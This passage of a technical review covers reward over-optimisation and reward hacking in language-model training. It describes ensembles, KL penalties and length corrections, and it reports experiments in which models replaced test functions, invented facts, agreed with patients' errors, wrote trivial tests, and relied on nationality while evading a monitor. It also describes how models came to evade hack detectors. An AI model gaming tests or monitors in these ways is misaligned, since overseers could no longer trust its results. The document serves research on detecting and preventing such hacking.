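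Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting the KL budget near $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one cannot extract more. Developers can use this to judge how the budget should grow, but not its exact size, because $p$ is a stylised quantity that nobody has measured. The bound levels off beyond this point instead of falling, so the warning that true reward may decline there comes from experiments such as Gao's.

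The researchers prove that a developer can come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound when $K$ and the amount of data are large. They do this by comparing every pair within a small set of responses. With 300,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 774 responses, whereas comparing each response only once would cover 600,000 responses but reveal little about each.

To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, generated 600 responses to each and paired them to give 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest average gold reward it reached.

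For the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. A curve using $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$. Curves using $\sqrt M$ and $M$ explained only 80.3% and 57.1%, so returns to data clearly diminish. The first two curves are hard to distinguish in this experiment because, over this range, $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by only about 4% of its total rise. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, however, the paper's statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$.

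The researchers found each peak by checking the gold reward at many values of $n$, so these fits test only how the peak depends on the amount of data, not whether the best KL budget is near $\log(pM)$.

They repeated the analysis with exponential reweighting, which approximates the ideal policy under a KL penalty by giving exponentially more weight to the higher-scoring responses among the 8,192 sampled. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve fitted both methods almost equally well. With the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n sampling and 99.1% for reweighting. With the largest, it explained 97.2% and 97.0%. The peaks of both methods therefore grow with data in the same way, though the two methods may not reach the same gold reward.

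These results also do not show that reinforcement learning follows the same rule. Reweighting changes how often a method picks each sampled response but cannot produce a new one, and its drift from the pool cannot exceed $\log 8{,}192$, or about 9 nats. Wolf and colleagues saw the largest differences in their PPO runs at 50 nats and above.

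## Experiments comparing KL penalties, ensembles and corrected reward models

Once a policy has drifted 50 nats from its starting point, its answers may be very different from those in the reward model's training data. A KL penalty limits this drift but does not change the reward model's scores. Developers can change the scores by combining several reward models or by subtracting a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. Researchers have compared these approaches mostly in gold-reward experiments like Gao's. A method that works with one optimiser can fail with another.

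### Three ways to combine scores

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. If $k$ models give scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$, the mean, *worst-case* and *uncertainty-weighted* scores are

$$\bar R=\frac1k\sum_i R_i,\qquad R_{\min}=\min_i R_i,\qquad R_{\text{unc}}=\bar R-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

The uncertainty-weighted rule subtracts the variance of the scores, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement costs.

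The table applies the rules to four invented answers, with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Poor, but one model is fooled | 1, 1, 1, 1, 11 | 3 | 1 | −5 |
| Excellent, but one model underrates it | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Poor, but all five models are fooled | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

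The mean ranks the second answer above the adequate one. The two conservative rules avoid that mistake, but they also reject the excellent answer. All three rules prefer the last answer because the models give it similar scores.

The conservative rules become more useful as the errors exploited by optimisation get larger. If one of five models overrates an answer by $e$ points and the other four agree, the mean score rises by $e/5$, which grows without limit as $e$ increases, while the worst-case score doesn't change. The uncertainty-weighted score changes by $0.2e-0.08e^2$, which is never more than 0.125.

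Taking the lowest score makes sense only if the models share a zero point, which training on comparisons does not provide. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 10 points below the others, it alone would determine the worst-case ranking for that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

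### A safeguard that held under only one optimiser

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation in language models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model 7 billion and the main proxies 44 million. Each ensemble contained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers also reversed 25% of the labels to reflect how often human raters disagree.

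They first used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. Neither conservative rule led to over-optimisation with clean or noisy labels, but averaging the ensemble's rewards did when the labels were noisy. At 12,500 samples, the ensembles beat the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

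When the researchers then trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the policy then gained much less gold reward. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, which would explain the smaller gain.

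Worst-case scoring was therefore enough on its own to prevent over-optimisation under best-of-n sampling, but not under PPO. A developer who tested it using best-of-n with 12,500 samples could reasonably have concluded that the KL penalty was unnecessary, and would then have over-optimised when running PPO without the penalty.

A likely reason is that PPO, unlike best-of-n sampling, can produce kinds of answer that the reward models never learned to compare, and all five may be wrong about these in the same direction. The experiment did not test this. PPO also seems to have drifted further, but the two methods' drift scales are not directly comparable. For PPO, Coste and colleagues used half the average squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is close to KL divergence only when the drift is small.

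With noisy labels, disagreement among the five models, measured by the variance of their scores, grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% under the uncertainty-weighted rule. Optimising the mean thus led the policy towards answers that some of the models overrated and others did not. Four models worked noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little.

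PPO made slower progress against proxy reward models with 1.3 billion parameters than against smaller ones, so the researchers doubled those runs to 6,000 steps. With the same number of steps, the larger proxies would have been optimised less.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Reward models that start from the same pretrained model may inherit the same errors, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good. To measure this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned every model five times on human-labelled data for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles accurately.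 This gave 25 reward models of each size for each task.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out examples from the training distribution, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But in best-of-16 selection on the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different answers more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining with the one that chose an answer also scored that answer higher than models with different pretraining did. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning therefore underestimates the uncertainty in a high score.

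One study compared five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Using the largest reward models and averaging the members' scores, it chose Reddit summaries by best-of-n sampling. The win rate against the starting policy was 90% with the first kind of ensemble, 87.3% with the second and 85.3% with a single reward model.

The choice of scoring rule mattered little in these best-of-n tests, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, by contrast, the mean failed. Eisenstein's team stopped at 64 draws, or 3.2 nats, and the mean may fail only under stronger optimisation. The two studies also used different models, data and amounts of label noise, which could also explain the difference.

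Reinforcement learning produced much more drift, and in some runs the judge's score fell while the training objective rose. This happened most with single reward models and often with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. With ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, it happened only at the smallest reward model size.

The judge in these tests was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the proxies. Results from a second judge, a PaLM 2 language model not trained on those data, showed more over-optimisation. A judge that shares training data with the proxy can also share its errors, making a control method look safer than it is.

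Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent several exploits. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the amount of text they shared with the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors easier to avoid. These figures measure how far the outputs moved from the training data, but they don't measure the loss of quality.

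Strong optimisation moves the policy far from the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles often underestimate uncertainty there, because every member may extrapolate in the same direction, although they estimate it well for close decisions within the training data.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give a formal account. They show that, for each input, the ideal policy under a KL penalty changes the average true reward by exactly

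$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(R,\ \frac{e^{\hat R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\hat R/\beta}]}\right).$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the factor by which optimisation multiplies an output's probability. The true reward falls if worse outputs tend to have larger factors.

They prove that if the members' errors are unbiased, training on a growing ensemble approaches the result of training on the gold reward. If the members share an error, training instead approaches the result of using a reward that contains that error. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1. With independent errors, averaging five models cuts the variance to 0.2. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 0.6, and adding more can't bring it below 0.5. With a weak KL penalty, the policy can then exploit the shared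 error however many models the ensemble has.

### Keeping the policy within the reward model's data

If shared errors lie mostly outside the training data, a developer can try to keep the policy's answers within that data. A KL penalty does this only indirectly, because it measures distance from the starting policy, whose answers may differ from those in the training comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how far the policy's answers depart from those in the comparisons.

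This method trains the reward model to also predict the next token in the answers it learned from. During PPO, this prediction shows whether each token the policy writes could plausibly have appeared at that point in the training answers. If not, the token is *unsupported*, and the algorithm assigns it the lowest possible value. Once the policy stops writing unsupported tokens, all other tokens have the same values as in ordinary training. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages good answers that are well represented in the comparisons but rare under the starting policy.

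The researchers first checked whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable scores. They compared answers generated during training with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The proxy and gold rewards ranked the two answers the same way in 75.9% of cases when the answers contained only supported tokens, but in only 58.1% when they contained unsupported tokens. Guessing would give 50%. The share of answers with unsupported tokens grew during training.

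In their main test, Dai and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter policy, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, and proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. They compared their method with plain PPO, a KL penalty, two conservative ensembles of four reward models, and a version of PPO that holds the proxy reward below a chosen threshold. Most of these alternatives over-optimised. With their method, gold reward kept rising for all three proxies and ended highest. It was still rising at KL divergences where gold reward had begun to fall in runs with a KL penalty.

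The thresholded version held the proxy reward close to the threshold, as intended, but still failed because the gold reward continued to change. Two policies with the same proxy reward can therefore differ in quality, so limiting the proxy reward alone does not prevent over-optimisation.

The method provably converges to the policy that scores best on the proxy among those that use only supported tokens. This does not protect against proxy errors on familiar answers, such as those of Wahi's common-error proxy. The researchers also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answers.

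### Pessimistic ensembles without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation trains no separate reward model, so an ensemble has to combine policies instead of scores. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the comparisons into separate subsets and train one policy on each. Coste and colleagues had given every ensemble member all the data, because reward models trained on less data performed worse. Separate subsets make the members' errors more independent but leave each member with fewer examples.

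The method, called PEPO, takes the lowest probability that any member gives an answer and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one member gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The lowest values are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which become 71%, 14% and 14%. Answers that only one member favours become unlikely. (The full method first adjusts the members to a common scale for each prompt.)

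Rescaling over every possible text is impossible, so PEPO draws an answer from one member and then accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is the lowest probability any member gives the answer divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. In the example, PEPO accepts 70% of draws. It needs more draws when the members disagree more. The large experiments used a faster approximation that applies the rule token by token.

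PEPO's guarantee, like the chi-squared method's, depends on how well the data cover the policy the developer hopes to match, but PEPO doesn't require the developer to know which distribution produced the answers in the data. However, the proof covers only finite lists of prompts and answers. The number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of possible answers, so it is of little practical use for free text.

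The experiments measured optimisation strength by the number of passes through the data. The win rate of ordinary direct preference optimisation rose for a few passes and then dropped sharply. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, using three ensemble members for a Llama model and two for each of two 7-billion-parameter models. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each member had less data. Stopping ordinary training at the lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because the win rate peaked at a different point.

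The researchers also compared PEPO with two earlier pessimistic methods. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points.

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared method | Preference optimisation plus imitation of good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
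| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Each figure comes from the method's best pass, so the table does not show which method degrades least with overtraining. The data also suited PEPO, because a mixture of models, including GPT-4, wrote the answers, and this violates the assumptions behind the other two methods. Since all of PEPO's members start from the same pretrained model, they can still share the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

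### When correcting one bias moves the problem

Ensembles guard against errors that nobody has identified, but some errors are already well known, especially the tendency of reward models to overrate long answers. One correction is to estimate how many points the model awards for length and subtract them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can push the policy towards another flaw, such as overconfidence.

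The mechanism depends on how traits correlate in the reference policy's answers. Suppose answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each normally distributed with a variance of 1. The proxy is the sum of all three, and the true reward is quality alone. With a KL penalty of weight 1, the ideal policy raises the average of each trait by the sum of its covariances with the three traits in the proxy. Subtracting length from the proxy removes the covariance with length from each sum.

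The table, adapted from the paper's proof, shows the effect of that correction for four reference policies. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated in all four.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

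The first case is a clean success. In the second, an improvement hides a rise in confidence. The third is harmful *bias substitution*, in which another unwanted trait changes and quality falls. In the fourth, the correction lowers quality by removing a useful signal. The correction does not change the proxy's weight on confidence. Confidence rises in the second and third cases because confident answers there tend to be short, so rewarding length had kept confidence down.

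Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can distinguish these four cases, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer. The proof requires the set to differ from the reference policy's output. If the answers come from the reference policy, a developer can reweight them to predict the effect of optimisation, but the prediction becomes unreliable once optimisation favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

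The researchers tested a length penalty with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces the better ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps against an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The penalty subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens, and they did four runs at each setting. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers.

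| Measure | Starting model | No length penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty lowered free-form accuracy by 15 points and raised stated confidence by 4. Training without the penalty changed neither by more than a point, so the penalty caused both changes. It also shortened answers and did not change multiple-choice accuracy, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have judged it a success. A sycophancy test, which measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, showed no significant change.

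The evidence that accuracy fell is stronger than the evidence for why. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, and lost accuracy accounts for 15 of them. The researchers did not directly test whether the policy had come to rely more on sounding confident, or check whether it refused more questions. They do note that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower and that a length penalty discourages hedging. The heavier penalty overcorrected for the effect of training on length, making answers shorter than the starting model's. The lighter one brought length back to about its starting level, and its effect on accuracy was within the margin of error. Even at the heavier setting, the 95% interval for accuracy was wide, from 29% to 52%.

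A second experiment tested two published length corrections under best-of-64 sampling with five reward models. One correction fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. When all answers to AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. On school mathematics problems, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-64 accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

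Some of the same researchers had developed the other correction, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four of them. The comparison used the curve-fitting correction at its default strength, so tuning it might have narrowed the difference.

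Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, including two where this appeared only in the new tests. Another twelve reported that the optimised policy improved, but not what happened to its other unwanted traits. The remaining thirteen did not measure the optimised policy's true reward.

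## Experiments on reinforcement learning with exploitable tests

In coding tasks, researchers can measure the true reward directly, because a complete set of tests shows whether a program works. To study reward hacking, they train a policy on a version of the tests with a known loophole and keep the complete tests hidden for grading. An answer is a hack if it passes the training tests but fails the hidden ones.

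Failure also tends to be more sudden with exploitable tests than with a learned reward model. A reward model usually has many errors of different sizes, and the true reward declines gradually as optimisation exploits them. Using a loophole in a test gives full reward immediately, but the starting policy may almost never use it. Training can't reinforce the exploit until the policy happens to find it, after which hacking can become the dominant behaviour within a few dozen steps.

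### A benchmark with one loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from the programming website LeetCode. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would check its solution, but not that any function it defined with that name would replace the real tests.

The researchers used GRPO for 200 steps, with 256 answers per step and three runs per method. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correctly formatted code.

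Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in only 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four steps. In every untreated run, the model still found the loophole after roughly 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked 79% of the evaluation problems. In another 14% of answers, they both solved the problem and replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

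Steady growth from such a low rate is easy to miss. If each step raised the odds of hacking by 8%, a policy that started at 0.09% would hack in 0.9% of answers at step 30, 8% at step 60, 48% at step 90 and 90% at step 120. A comparison at step 30 would show almost no hacking under any method, so it could not show which safeguards work.

How quickly a model learns to hack depends on the model and the loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Larger Qwen3 models trained on these problems learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, found that hacking rebounded in a repeatable three-phase pattern in both models they studied, so a low hacking rate partway through a run does not show that it will stay low.

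### Penalising and discarding detected hacks

*Steering RL Training* compares two ways of using a detector. Penalising subtracts 3 points from each flagged answer, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. Discarding leaves flagged answers out of the training update, so they neither encourage nor discourage any behaviour.

With a perfect detector, both methods worked, keeping the hacking rate at about 0% with penalising and 0.9% with discarding. Both also produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole. The researchers did not expect this improvement and could not explain it.

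They then tried less accurate detectors. They simulated two by randomly flipping the perfect detector's verdicts until 90% or 70% were right. For another, they used examples of hacking to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The last was an AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was right only about half the time during training but caught 85–95% of hacks.

Penalising answers flagged by the probe kept hacking at 0% in all three runs, but discarding them failed in one of three. With the judge, discarding failed in two of three runs, while penalising still protected against hacking. Across all five detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four of the 15 runs with discarding and one of the 15 with penalties. This is only weak evidence for penalties, because a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time if the two methods were equally good.

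The ranking reverses for coding skill. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with a penalty. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, so penalising a wrongly flagged answer discourages the sound code in it, whereas discarding that answer only wastes it. However, discarding too many answers leaves few in each update, which gives any undetected hack a large influence.

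Detector accuracy correlated with better coding under both methods, at 0.83 for discarding and 0.75 for penalties. The researchers found no significant relationship between accuracy and the final rate of hacking. Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a rate of 40–60%, so averages were misleading. Penalising with the 90% detector gave an average of 15%, but this came from one failed run, probably near 45%, and two near zero. No run penalised with the 70% detector failed, although that detector made three times as many mistakes.

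### Why discarding can let hacking grow

Discarding can fail even when the detector catches every hack. Suppose a policy solves 20% of problems whether or not it replaces the tests, and its answers always pass the replacement tests. Assuming a perfect detector, the table compares ordinary answers with 100 answers that replace the tests.

| Treatment | Test-replacing answers kept | Their average reward | Average reward of ordinary answers |
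|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Penalising | 100 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Discarding | 20 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

Discarding removes the 80 test-replacing answers that were wrong and keeps the 20 that were right. These all earn full marks, so training reinforces replacing the tests. A policy that has learned to do this will hack whenever it can't solve the problem. With the penalty, replacing the tests earns the same on average as leaving them alone, so training doesn't favour it.

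In the benchmark, attempts to replace the tests persisted and grew under discarding, though actual hacks were rare after 200 steps. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (ICML 2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained the same model on the same loophole for 400 steps, with ten runs per method. Discarding with a perfect detector failed in four of its ten longer runs.

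The result may be partly due to chance rather than the extra steps alone. If discarding fails in 40% of runs, three runs would all succeed about a fifth of the time. Either way, the 0.9% rate in the shorter experiment greatly understated the risk. To reduce that risk, the researchers suggest pairing discarding with a more sensitive detector, which also removes many of the failed attempts.

### How large a penalty has to be

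The rewards in the coding task show roughly when a penalty is large enough. Let $s$ be the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem, $P$ the penalty, $h$ the share of hacks that the detector flags and $f$ the share of honest answers it flags by mistake. An honest attempt earns $0.5+3s-Pf$ on average, and a successful hack earns $3.5-Ph$. Hacking therefore pays when

$$s<1-\frac{P}{3}(h-f).$$

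The table shows this formula's results for a perfect detector, the simulated 90% detector, and a probe from the ICML paper at two settings. Wong and colleagues trained that probe on general examples of deception instead of examples of this hack. Its detection rates come from tests run before reinforcement learning began.

| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Hacking pays below this solve rate, $P=1.5$ | $P=3$ | $P=6$ |
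|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 50% | never | never |
| 90% accurate, random errors | 90% | 10% | 60% | 20% | never |
| Probe, standard setting | 51% | 10% | 79% | 59% | 17% |
| Probe, strict setting | 13% | 1% | 94% | 88% | 76% |

The starting model solved about 20% of these problems on average, and many problems less often. Hacking can therefore still be worthwhile on the hardest problems, even with the 90% detector and a 3-point penalty. This matches the one failed penalty run in the earlier benchmark, where hacks earned more than the average answer even after penalties. The formula shows what training will reinforce once the policy finds the loophole, but not whether the policy will find it within 200 steps.

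The ICML results broadly agree with the formula. Most runs with the standard probe and a 3-point penalty still ended in hacking. Penalties of 1.5 points, or detectors set to flag very few answers, did not reduce hacking. Larger penalties and more sensitive detectors suppressed it better but could also do harm. When the researchers doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, four runs in ten ended up producing almost only wrong answers.

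Detection rates also change during training. In some runs the policy came to evade the detector, though this happened less when the researchers used a probe to discard answers than when they used it to penalise them. Accuracy measured before training was therefore a poor guide to the results of training. Two AI judges, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1, both classified about 85% of a fixed set of answers correctly, but models trained with penalties from GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, against 12.7% with Qwen3-235B.

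Easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. Wong and colleagues compared two problem sets, one where the starting model solved 20% of problems and one where it solved 49%. All untreated runs on the harder set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easier set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easier set.

GRPO calculates an answer's advantage by taking its reward, subtracting the average for answers to the same problem, and dividing by their standard deviation. A rare hack therefore has an advantage of 2.0 when the solve rate is 20%, but only 1.0 when it is 49%. Doubling the runs on easier problems to 800 steps hardly changed the hacking rate, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking.

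### Medical advice and biographies

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an ICLR 2026 paper by the same researchers, added a medical task. Models trained with the paper's best methods performed as well as models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in hacking. The ICML paper also covers the medical task and adds one in which the model writes short biographies.

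In the medical task, a patient asks a question and suggests an answer, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half a point for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient. The model learns to agree with patients' mistakes even though correct answers earn more. It already did this sometimes before training, so the rate rose gradually rather than suddenly from near zero.

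For biographies, the reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. *Detail* depends on how many factual claims the model makes, *correctness* is the share of those claims supported by the opening of the person's Wikipedia page, and *quality* comes from an AI judge. Detail counts double, and models exploited this loophole by inventing facts.

Wong and colleagues compared a basic detector with an improved design for both tasks. They made the detectors more sensitive, replaced the hardest training problems with easier ones, used a more capable judge, and switched the probe from penalising to discarding.

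In the medical task, the basic design with the probe did not reduce hacking, while the improved one cut it by 22.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The improved judge cut hacking by 23.2 points with no loss of accuracy. Both improved versions returned hacking to about the level of a model trained without the loophole.

The biography results were less even:

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
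|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, untreated | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The researchers count a biography as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness is below 0.20. The improved judge almost eliminated such biographies, but about two-thirds of the model's claims were still unsupported, compared with about half without the loophole. The improved probe barely helped, because it detected only about 30% of the hacks that appeared during training.

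The paper's overall performance measure weights the three scores equally and subtracts a small penalty for over-simple writing. By this measure the untreated model is better, scoring 1.46 against 1.25 for the model trained with the improved judge. Unlike in the coding task, the hidden measure here is itself a proxy, and a model can score well on it by making many false claims.

Some rankings carried over to the medical and biography tasks. More sensitive detectors helped on both, and the more capable judge was essential for biographies. On the coding task, penalties still suppressed hacking better than discarding. It is unclear whether this holds on the new tasks, because the researchers changed the method and other settings at the same time. Discarding and easier problems both helped the medical probe but slightly hurt the biography probe.

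### Inoculation prompting and other alternatives

*Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction during training that permits or encourages the model to exploit the loophole, then removes it afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to hack only when asked. Hacking during training is therefore expected, and the method should be judged by how the model behaves without the instruction.

In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation prompting gave modest and inconsistent protection. Some runs ended with little hacking, while in others the model learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best explained the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding skill the most. Developers can use such a prompt only for a loophole they already know about. The experiment did not test whether inoculation can also stop hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, as Anthropic has reported.

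Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) made an independent comparison in *Countdown-Code*, where a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and can cheat by editing either the problem or the test that checks the answer. Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 answers from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. After further reinforcement learning, one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in 96% of its answers.

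The researchers tested several remedies on that model. All of them brought cheating below 20% during training, but their effects on true reward, here the share of problems solved honestly, were very different:

- Under a strict instruction not to alter the tests, true reward fell to zero. A milder instruction left it near 0.4.
- Inoculation prompting nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed the instruction. True reward fell early in training and only partly recovered.
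- Penalties let true reward recover and keep improving. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better.
- Removing every cheating example before fine-tuning gave the highest true reward, about 0.78, and kept cheating near zero throughout.

Cheating rates differed little between these remedies, so a developer who looked only at those rates might have chosen an instruction that destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Penalties had an advantage in this experiment because cheating always required editing a file, which made detection perfect. In both studies, penalties worked better than inoculation when detection was good, but the results differ on how reliably inoculation prevents cheating afterwards.

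Ward and Hu (2026) found in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that penalising detected hacks and discarding them can both fail when detection is imperfect. They instead added two sets of parameters to the model, used the detector to steer unwanted behaviour into one of them, and deleted that set after training. This reduced or stopped the hacking while keeping the improvement on the intended task, in models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters.

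*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, an ICML 2026 paper, uses a method that needs no detector. It applies a KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt and does not penalise changes to its answers. The hacking rate stayed below 3% on three tasks where it reached up to 100% with ordinary training.

### Judging each step by foresight

An agent that acts over several steps can use an early step to make a later reward easier to earn. A detector may miss this because no single action is obviously wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses the problem by changing what training optimises.

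Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action $a_i$, taken in situation $s_i$, according to its own reward plus the rewards that follow:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the sum with an overseer's judgement, $r^A$, of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task:

$$r(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i).$$

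The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The first step earns up to 1 point for correct tests, with no credit for covering difficult cases. The second earns up to 1 point for passing them. Suppose the model's code would pass half of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set. Ordinary training counts the points from both steps when rewarding the choice of tests, giving 1.5 for the thorough set and 2.0 for the trivial one, so it favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the points from the first step, which are 1 for either set, so it favours neither.

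The experiment supported this. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and got a high measured reward, but its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code did much better on the hidden tests. Both methods used the same reward for each step, so the difference came from how training assigned credit. The setting was artificial, however, because to leave room for improvement the researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions.

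In another experiment, a model summarises a loan application, then decides whether to approve the loan using only the summary. A monitor penalises any mention of the applicant's nationality. The data are biased so that nationality predicts the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, decisions came to depend on nationality even though the monitor almost never applied a penalty. With MONA, decisions did not depend on nationality, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

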